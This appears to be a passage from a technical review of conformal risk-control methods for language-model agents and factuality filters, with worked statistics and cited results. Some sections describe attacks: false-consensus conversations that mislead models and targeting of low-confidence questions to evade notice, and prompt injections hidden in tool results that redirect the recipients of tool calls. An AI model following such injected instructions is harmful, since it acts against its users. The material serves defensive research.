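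Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two tasks. In the first, a system chose which data points to learn from in three regression datasets, where some points were off limits. With α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the target while the system's predictions improved, sometimes more than they did without the limit. In the second, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic test imitating biological molecule design. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals became infeasible. Moderate limits, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate is acceptable for a simulated search but not for most agents, and neither task involved an agent using tools. A third experiment, on medical questions, concerned the threshold of a claim filter and involved no change of policy.

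### Small changes over long runs

Prinster and colleagues describe the method for one action per round. To certify a whole run, a developer would have to treat all its actions together. The tools' responses cancel out of the likelihood ratio between the new and old policies, because both use the same tools, but the ratios for the agent's own actions multiply. If each of 20 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the run is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely.

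The weights matter mainly because of the imaginary future run. If the policy hasn't changed, 19 error-free calibration runs are enough to support α = 0.05. If the imaginary run has a weight of 38 and the recorded runs have an average weight of 1, the developer needs about 730 runs, even if all of them are error-free. To keep the ratio for the whole run at 1.2, the ratio per step could average only about 1.009.

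The typical loss of information is smaller than this worst case. Suppose each step is a choice between two actions. The old policy chooses each with probability 0.5, while the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio for a step is then 1.2 or 0.8, and most runs contain some of each. The effective sample size falls to about 46% of the number of runs after 20 steps and about 2% after 100, so even a modest change of policy makes old runs nearly useless for long tasks.

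### Updating the policy over many rounds

Conformal Policy Control's guarantee is marginal, so an unlucky calibration set could still lead to a policy whose true risk is well above α. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a stricter guarantee, that in every round of updates the chosen policy's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

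Each policy depends on earlier data and also determines what data the agent collects next, a problem statisticians call feedback covariate shift. To weight the past cases, Guo and colleagues pool them with the next case, ignore the order, and ask how likely each one is to have come last, given the sequence of policies. Twenty cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the researchers approximate these probabilities. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives to each action, then rescale it until every row and column sums to 1. The last row contains the weights.

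The approximation can be rough when there are few cases. Suppose the refund agent handled one request under the safe policy and one under the new policy. It passed one on and paid the other. The exact probability that the payment came second is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Each row and column of the table already sums to 1, so the approximation gives 80%. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their own tests.

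Picking the best of many candidate policies also favours those whose estimated risk is too low. The method simulates how large the worst underestimate could be across all the candidates and adds that margin to every estimate. It then chooses among the policies whose adjusted estimate is at most α, or uses a known safe policy if there are none.

This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the probability of exceeding α falls to δ or below as the number of rounds grows, but it gives no bound for any particular number of rounds. It also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1, an average of two rounds in 20 could exceed α.

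The researchers set a 4% limit on missed cancers in a breast cancer diagnosis task that started with 50 cases. A version of their method that controls only the expected risk stayed below the limit from the start, while the alternatives needed more data first. The high-probability version had the lowest risk on this task, on a stock-picking task and on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions for language models. But only the diagnosis and stock-picking tasks involved policies that learned from their own results. The SafetyBench test used a fixed sequence of model versions, and a further test on medical questions used no policy updates. The work is therefore not yet evidence about language-model agents that learn as they act.

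### What an outside change can cost

Policy control relies on knowing the probabilities under both policies. When a tool or the users change, nobody knows the corresponding ratio. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, instead limit how much of the guarantee such a change can destroy. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), their bound is

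P(success) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ).

The developer gives each calibration run a weight, and w̃ᵢ is the weight of run i after rescaling so that all the weights, including the new run's, sum to one. Z is the whole set of data, including the new run, and Zⁱ is the same data with run i and the new run swapped. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the runs are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the data, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds for any weights.

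Suppose a developer has 99 calibration runs, and a search tool changed after the first 80. Assume a distance of 0.3 for each old run and zero for each recent one. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the possible loss is 80/100 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only 66% success. If each old run has a tenth of the weight of a recent one, the possible loss falls to about 8.6 points and the bound rises to 81%. Using only the 19 recent runs restores the 90% guarantee, but 19 runs are too few for an α below 0.05.

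In practice, the developer doesn't know the distances, so the bound supports the advice of Angelopoulos and colleagues to give recent data more weight but doesn't produce a success rate that anyone can promise. It also requires weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover ToolChain-CRC's weights, which depend on the contents of the runs. A large enough change makes the bound useless. In Li's cross-dataset test, no prediction set contained the correct category, so the possible loss must have been close to the entire promised success rate.

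### Correcting the error level after each run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the working error level after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the output at time t was wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each error lowers the working level by 0.045, which makes the system more cautious. Each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one error.

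The working level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the level is below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't make an error and the level rises again. When it is above 1, the method returns no answers, which counts as an error and lowers the level. Adding up the adjustments shows that the average error rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT) after T outputs. In this example, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 outputs and 21 points after 100.

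This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. But it covers the average over a long period, not the probability that any particular run succeeds. A system could fail repeatedly in the week after a tool changes and still meet the guarantee by being too cautious for months. The method also requires feedback soon after each run on whether the output was right. An agent's developer may learn this only weeks later, or never for the runs that the system stopped.

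With a small step size γ, the method adapts slowly, while a large γ can make the error rate swing up and down (*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift*, 2025). Several later methods adjust γ automatically. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès also prove bounds for shorter periods. These bounds depend on how quickly the ideal error level moves, and they translate into success rates only if the success rate changes smoothly with the error level. The corresponding 2021 result required a known shift size, a particular statistical model of the data and a predictor that never retrains.

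### When other agents mislead the model

An attacker who chooses when and where failures happen can do more harm than a random change of the same size. Hu and Su tested this with language models that see one another's answers in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026). They calibrated four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. The prediction set contained every option whose probability was above a cut-off. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which several other models all gave the same wrong answer.

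At a 90% target, the share of sets containing the correct answer fell to 73.9%. The share was above 93% when the other models all gave the correct answer or disagreed with one another. With a separate cut-off for each model, the share fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

Coverage fell more on questions where the models were unsure. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make a combined predictor, and looked at the tenth of questions where it was just confident enough for the sets to include the correct answer. Coverage on those questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while overall coverage was still 75.7%.

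An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the answers. One who targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence reduced coverage on them from 92.2% to 51.9%. Using an unrelated model to choose the questions worked almost as well. Because the attacker left the other 90% alone, overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, which an operator might mistake for ordinary variation. Adaptive conformal inference would respond by enlarging every prediction set until average coverage recovered, but the sets for the targeted questions could still miss the correct answer far more often than the rest.

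Hu and Su also tested a rule under which the system acts alone if the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. Among questions where the conversation changed the combined predictor's first choice from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, which was the largest model they tested and the most confident before the conversation.

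Reweighting by question can't correct this, because the questions are the same and only the models' answers have changed. If the developer counts the conversation as part of the input, reweighting requires a ratio between ordinary and hostile conversations. But the attacker can change the conversation after seeing the developer's estimate, so no fixed ratio exists.

Calibrating on questions with hostile conversations restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under normal conditions. This method also requires knowing what the attack will look like. Calibrating on complete runs, including the messages between agents, can account for the ordinary influence of honest agents on one another, but not for an attacker who changes tactics afterwards.

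Hu and Su's experiments used invented conversations and multiple-choice questions, and did not attack a deployed multi-agent system. They suggest measuring how often false agreement changes each candidate model's answer before choosing a model, because this rate predicted the loss of coverage much better than accuracy or confidence did. They also recommend that, where other agents can influence a model, the system not act on its own when a prediction set contains a single answer.

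## What an average guarantee says about one case, and what filtering costs

Even if new cases fully resemble the calibration cases, a 90% guarantee can hold while one group of cases often fails. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are routine and succeed 98% of the time, while the other 20% are unusual and succeed 58% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a user with an unusual task faces a 42% chance of failure.

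*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) explains that a developer whose method makes no strong assumptions about the data can guarantee 90% for every individual case only by returning useless outputs. Almost every prompt is unique, so the calibration set rarely contains another example of the same prompt. The developer can, however, make a guarantee for each of several groups of cases. The table shows the effect on 1,000 tasks.

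| Rule | Failures in 800 routine tasks | Failures in 200 unusual tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, 90% on average | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| 90% in each group | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 98% for routine tasks, 90% for unusual ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Equalizing failure rates moves failures from unusual tasks to routine ones without reducing the total. The last rule reduces the total, but only by deleting more text or stopping more runs than the first rule does.

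### A cut-off for each group

The simplest solution is to calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough examples of each. A set of 99 calibration tasks would include only about 20 unusual ones, too few for an α below 1/21 in that group. Separate calibration also doesn't work when groups overlap, as questions about medicines and questions from one website might.

Cherian and colleagues allow overlapping groups by extending a 2023 method from Gibbs and colleagues. As in Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, each calibration answer has a score, the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. Instead of taking one quantile of these scores, the method fits a cut-off g(x) that depends on features of the prompt x. The fit minimises the average pinball loss, which for a difference r between an answer's score and its cut-off is

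(1 − α)r if r ≥ 0, and α|r| if r < 0.

With α = 0.1, a cut-off that is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount. If g is a single number, the loss is smallest when 10% of the scores lie above it. Raising g slightly from there lowers the loss at a rate of 0.9 for each score above it and raises it at a rate of 0.1 for each score below it. These effects cancel because 10% × 0.9 = 90% × 0.1. If g has an adjustable term for each group, the same balance has to hold within every group.

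The fit must also include the new answer, whose score is unknown. The method tries different values for that score, refits g each time, and uses the largest value that doesn't exceed the cut-off fitted with it. With a small random adjustment, the success rate, averaged over calibration sets, is exactly 1 − α in every group the developer named in advance.

Cherian and colleagues filter claims one at a time, but their argument requires only one number per answer and a loss that can't decrease as the output grows. An ancestor-closed filter meets both conditions if annotators' labels are consistent with its dependency graph, so it could also use group-specific cut-offs.

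They tested the method on biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, allowing up to three false claims in each. With a single cut-off, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views. Group cut-offs brought the rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. As a result, readers lost the most text about the people who are hardest to look up elsewhere.

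### A lower promise for harder prompts

If the filter would have to delete nearly everything, the developer can choose a weaker guarantee. In one example, a user asks GPT-3.5-Turbo how often a shingles vaccine is required. The filter deletes almost the whole answer to meet a 90% guarantee, but keeps almost all of it at 63%.

Cherian and colleagues call this level-adaptive conformal prediction. They use separate data to learn which error level α(x) would keep at least 70% of the claims for a given prompt, then calibrate with that level in the pinball loss. The user sees the answer along with a stated probability that it contains no errors. Among prompts in the same group with stated probabilities between, for example, 60% and 65%, the share of answers without errors matches the average stated probability. On a set of medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%,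 and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

The drawback is that the user no longer chooses the error rate. A patient may find a 63% guarantee more informative than a 90% average over all questions, but it isn't enough to act on. The guarantee also still applies to a group of similar prompts rather than to a single prompt. Finer groups make it more specific, but combining ten ranges of guarantee with eight topics already requires 80 adjustable terms, and more terms can slow the computation and reduce retention.

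A better score lets the filter keep more claims at the same level of reliability. On the medical questions, with a 90% target, filtering with a score that combined four existing confidence measures kept an average of 39% of the claims, compared with 24% for the agreement count. The researchers learned the weights for the four measures by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the cut-off responds to a small change in the weights. The fitted function g passes exactly through a few of the calibration scores, which determine it, so the researchers can calculate how far a small change in those scores moves the cut-off.

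Training a score only to do well on average can make the original problem worse. In a synthetic test with one noisy region, a score trained this way sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but the intervals in the noisy region very often missed the true value. Training with the group conditions avoided this.

### Thresholds predicted from the prompt

A developer may not know in advance which groups matter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on one part of the labelled data to predict a suitable threshold τ̂(x) from a numerical summary of the prompt's text. On another part, the method divides each answer's tolerable risk by its predicted threshold and calibrates the ratio in the usual way. It keeps a new claim if the claim's risk divided by τ̂(x)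 is within the calibrated cut-off.

Suppose the network predicts thresholds of 0.6 for a question about an invention and 0.2 for one about an artwork, and the calibrated ratio is 0.9. The filter keeps claims with risks up to 0.54 in the first answer and up to 0.18 in the second. If the network's predictions are poor, calibration still preserves the average guarantee, but the success rate can differ between kinds of prompt.

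The researchers tested this on 300 answers in each of eight categories, with a target of 80%. The results below are for Gemma-3 12B.

| | One threshold | Predicted thresholds | Separate calibration by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest success rate in a category | 65.1% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Highest success rate in a category | 87.7% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Average distance from 80% | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points |

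The predicted thresholds gave results close to those of separate calibration, without using the category labels. But the formal guarantee covers only the overall average, so a new kind of prompt could still have a low success rate. The rates also varied more between random splits of the data, because some of the labelled answers were used to train the network.

The filter still removed most of the correct claims, about 81% from Gemma's answers and 82% from Mistral 7B's, whether it used a single threshold or predicted ones. The predicted thresholds only shifted deletions between categories. In Gemma's answers, the share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks, the category with the lowest success rate under a single threshold, and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions.

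### Training a score for the dependency graph

Better scores matter even more for the ancestor-closed filter, because wrongly rejecting one premise removes every claim that depends on it. Differentiable Coherent Factuality (Hittesdorf and colleagues, ICML 2026) is a training method that adjusts a risk score so that this filter keeps as many true claims as possible.

Gradient descent can't use the filter directly. A tiny change in a risk score usually changes nothing in the output, and occasionally it removes several claims at once, so the output gives no indication of which way to adjust the score. The researchers replace each yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1. At threshold τ, a claim with risk r gets the value

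p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ − r)/T)).

The temperature T controls how gradually p changes around the threshold. As T approaches zero, p approaches 1 for claims below the threshold and 0 for claims above it.

The method includes the ancestor rule by taking a weighted geometric mean of the values for a claim and all its ancestors. In the garden example, the price of the cable (risk 0.2) depends on the diagonal (0.4) and the sides (0.1). At τ = 0.35 and T = 0.05, the values are 0.95 for the price, 0.27 for the diagonal and 0.99 for the sides, and their equally weighted mean is 0.63. The real filter would delete the price because the diagonal's risk is above the threshold. With T = 0.01, the mean falls to 0.19, and it approaches zero as T shrinks further. A plain product would be closer to the real rule, but it would penalise long chains even when every step is probably sound.

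The method uses similar approximations for the largest acceptable threshold in each answer and for the quantile across answers. In each round of training, it calibrates on one part of the training data, filters another part, and adjusts the score to keep more true claims. After training, the ordinary filter uses the learned score, so the approximations affect only the quality of the score. The guarantee still holds if the final calibration uses fresh answers.

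The learned score is a logistic regression on 30 features, including the agreement count, a claim's position, and its place in the graph. The table compares it with the original frequency-based score on MATH, at four of the eight levels the researchers analysed. The problems have an average of 7.3 claims each.

| Target | Success rate, original score | Success rate, learned score | Claims kept, original score | Claims kept, learned score |
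|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97.09% | 96.55% | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| 95% | 94.85% | 95.55% | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| 92% | 91.82% | 94.14% | 2.31 | 3.69 |
| 90% | 89.68% | 89.64% | 3.33 | 5.99 |

The advertised gain of 141% is the increase from 0.73 to 1.76 claims at the 97% target, where the filter still keeps only about a quarter of the answer. The relative gain at the 90% target is smaller but more useful, because the filter keeps 82% of the claims instead of 46%. At the 98% and 99% targets, it removes everything.

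With the learned score, the success rate was below target at four of the eight levels, including the one with the largest gain. Each shortfall was less than half a percentage point, which is within ordinary sampling error for 202 problems. A larger concern is that the researchers describe no separate calibration set for choosing the final cut-off, only a training set, a validation set for deciding when to stop training, and a test set. If they chose the cut-off on answers also used to train the score, the exchangeability argument wouldn't apply.

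On FELM, the learned score met nine of ten targets. It kept more claims than the original at the strictest and loosest targets but fewer in the middle. At a 92% target, for example, it kept 52.7% of claims, while the original kept 61.3%. FELM's reasoning chains are shorter, and the agreement count alone works better there.

The learned score kept nine of the 12 claims in the correct solution that used Vieta's formulas, all of which the agreement count had rejected. Another answer contained a false claim that also appeared in all five alternative answers, so the original filter kept it and six other claims. The learned score rejected all seven, partly because the false claim had no premises in the graph. But the researchers acknowledge a risk in relying on the graph's shape, since wrong reasoning can also be well connected.

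A standard classifier trained to label claims correctly kept almost nothing at strict levels. At a 91% target, the learned score on average ranked false claims slightly above true ones, yet it kept twice as many claims as the original. As with CROP, how well a score separates true from false claims overall doesn't determine how much text it can certify. But the training optimises the average over all problems, so, as Hittesdorf and colleagues note, it could leave some topics less reliable than others.

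### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

For an agent, the hidden group may be one argument of a tool call. In a call to send an email, for example, the body may draw on a web page the agent has read, but text from that page should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and calibrates a separate threshold for each role. An argument gets a higher risk score when it resembles untrusted text more than it resembles the user's request.

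If a role makes up a share p of all arguments, an overall limit of α allows a failure rate of up to α/p in that role. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in the data, so a 1% overall limit could allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. The worst case occurred on InjecAgent, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in tool results. With GPT-4o-mini and an overall limit of 10%, only 2.9% of all arguments were both corrupted and allowed through, but these included every target that an attacker had changed. The rule with a separate limit for targets blocked all of them.

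Giving failures in important roles more weight didn't solve the problem while all roles shared one threshold, because a threshold strict enough for recipients also blocks many legitimate email bodies. With a 1% limit on target failures, every weighting the researchers tried either exceeded the limit, by as much as 20 percentage points, or reduced task completion to 0.4% for one of the six models. Separate thresholds kept target failures at or below 0.3%, with 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks completed.

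That completion rate is low, as the main comparison on six models also shows.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are restored | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Separate limits by role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

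Part of the difference comes from the limits, which were 10% for the whole-call rule and 1% or 2% for the target role. The figures also come from recorded runs, whereas a live agent might recover after a blocked call or try something worse.

The limit for each role applies to an average over attacked and ordinary arguments. In these tests, attackers had tried to influence 85% to 94% of the targets. If they tried to influence only 1% in normal use, a rule that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe a version calibrated only on attacked arguments, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

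Some roles are too rare to certify separately. Each calibration set had at most 22 credentials, and some had none. Certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence would require about 300 credentials, but the researchers had only about 91 across all six models. They pooled credentials with targets and commands so that they could certify a 1% limit for the combined group. If credentials are a tenth of that group, the pooled limit allows 10% of them to fail.

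The calibration examples here are single arguments, so dependence within a run becomes a problem again. Several recipients in one run may come from the same web page, and counting them separately overstates the evidence. Using one argument of each role per run avoids this but leaves fewer examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of tool, the order of the calls, or actions the agent should have taken but didn't.

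### A bound for the case at hand

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to estimate the reliability of the current case. Three language models debate a question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the k most similar past debates and computes a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right:

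L = (share of those debates with a right answer) − b − √(log(T|K|/δ) / (2k)).

Here b allows for differences between the past debates and the current one, T is the number of rounds, |K| is the number of values of k the system tries, and δ is the permitted chance that the bounds fail. The system answers if L is high enough. Otherwise it continues the debate or passes the question to a person.

The last term alone rules out a strong guarantee. With the researchers' settings (T = 4, three values of k up to 512, and δ = 0.03), it is at least 0.076, so the bound couldn't exceed 92.4% even if all 512 similar debates had ended in a right answer.

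The bound also relies on two assumptions that ordinary conformal methods don't need. The allowance b must be large enough, and the summary used to find similar debates must not omit anything that makes the current answer less reliable. The default summary has only two numbers, the models' average probability for their preferred answer and its lead over the next one. Two debates with the same numbers count as identical, even if one is about a subject the models know little about. The guarantee therefore covers a small group of similar cases, under assumptions that the developer can test but not prove.

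On the benchmarks where the method answered a useful share of questions, it answered up to 84% of them without a person, and up to 96% of those answers were right. Wrong answers used only 9% to 12% of the error budget, mostly because of how the researchers set it. They chose each budget so that usage would be at most 10% on part of the training data, and the budget could be as high as five times the system's ordinary error rate.

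### Rare and irreversible actions

An average guarantee is least useful for failures that must almost never happen. Calibrating a rule to a failure limit of one in a thousand takes at least 999 labelled runs if none fails, and at least 1,999 if the rule accepts one failed run. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed rule meets the limit takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to contain the dangerous action. If an agent deletes records in 1% of its runs, 999 runs include only about ten deletions, which can support a limit of about 9% on failures per deletion. Collecting 999 deletions would take about 100,000 runs. Testers could save time by asking for deletions, but their requests might not resemble those of users.

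A loss of 0 or 1 also counts a deleted database the same as a wrong date. Suppose the developer sets the loss at 1 for a deleted database and 0.01 for a wrong date, with α = 0.001. The guarantee then limits deletions to one in a thousand runs, but allows wrong dates in up to 10% of runs if there are no deletions. This better reflects the harm, but it doesn't reduce the number of calibration runs required, because conformal risk control still assumes the largest possible loss for the new run. The rule allows no wrong dates in 999 calibration runs, and either 100 wrong dates or one deletion in 1,999.

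The weights are also hard to choose. If losing the database is a million times worse than a wrong date, the wrong date's loss becomes 0.000001 and the guarantee places almost no limit on wrong dates. Setting separate limits for the two failures avoids this, but the limit on deletions still needs as much data.

A fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion, needs no calibration runs. Rahman and colleagues show that their method approaches a fixed rule of blocking every argument its detector flags as the permitted error rate approaches zero. That rule still lets through attacks the detector misses. Mandatory approval covers every deletion, but the person may approve requests without reading them.

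### The guarantee depends on the labels

All these success rates depend on a judgement of what counts as an error. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers to the medical questions, and Cherian and colleagues then had it judge each claim against a reference answer. Another language model had written many of the references. The 90% guarantee therefore means GPT-3.5-Turbo would find no unsupported claim in 90% of the filtered answers.

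If the judge marks true claims as false, the cut-off becomes stricter and the filter deletes more text, but the guarantee still holds. If the judge misses false claims, the true error rate can exceed α by up to the probability that a filtered output contains an error the judge missed. This probability grows with the number of claims in the output. For example, if each of ten claims left after filtering has an independent 1% chance of being such an error, about 9.6% of outputs contain at least one. With α = 0.1, the true error rate could then be almost 20%.

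Rubashevskii and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgements on 40 claims and found an F1 score of 0.898. Most disagreements were true claims that GPT-4o had marked as wrong, which is the safer kind of mistake. But the sample is too small to rule out false claims marked as correct. Even if GPT-4o had made no such mistakes in the sample, their true rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. The check also doesn't measure how labelling mistakes changed the success rate of whole filtered answers.

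Two tests give some idea of the effect of imperfect labels. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked silver labels against gold ones, and Rahman and colleagues deliberately gave some arguments the wrong role. In the second test, 1.9% of targets were corrupted and allowed through when 10% of the roles were wrong, and 4.5% were when 30% of the roles were wrong. Neither test covers a judge that misses factual errors.

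Errors that the judge misses matter most when they also get a low risk score, because the filter keeps them and calibration counts them as correct. Such errors are more likely when similar models write, score and judge the answers. People would detect them by checking a random sample of filtered outputs, but not by checking only the claims that the judge marked as wrong.

### Use in deployed agents

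The experiments used benchmarks, simulations, recorded runs and research robots, so they don't establish how well a guarantee works in an agent with real customers. Some of the researchers work at companies that could deploy one. Wang and Xie, for example, are at Amazon Web Services, and one of their co-authors is at General Motors, but their results above come from public question sets. Some developers may use such a guarantee without reporting it, since companies don't have to publish the details of their safeguards.

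Besides a success rate, a useful report from a developer would need to include when the calibration runs took place, how they were labelled, what share of runs the system stopped, and the failure rate among those it allowed to finish. It would also need to include results for rare kinds of task, because a system could meet its overall target while failing on most of them.
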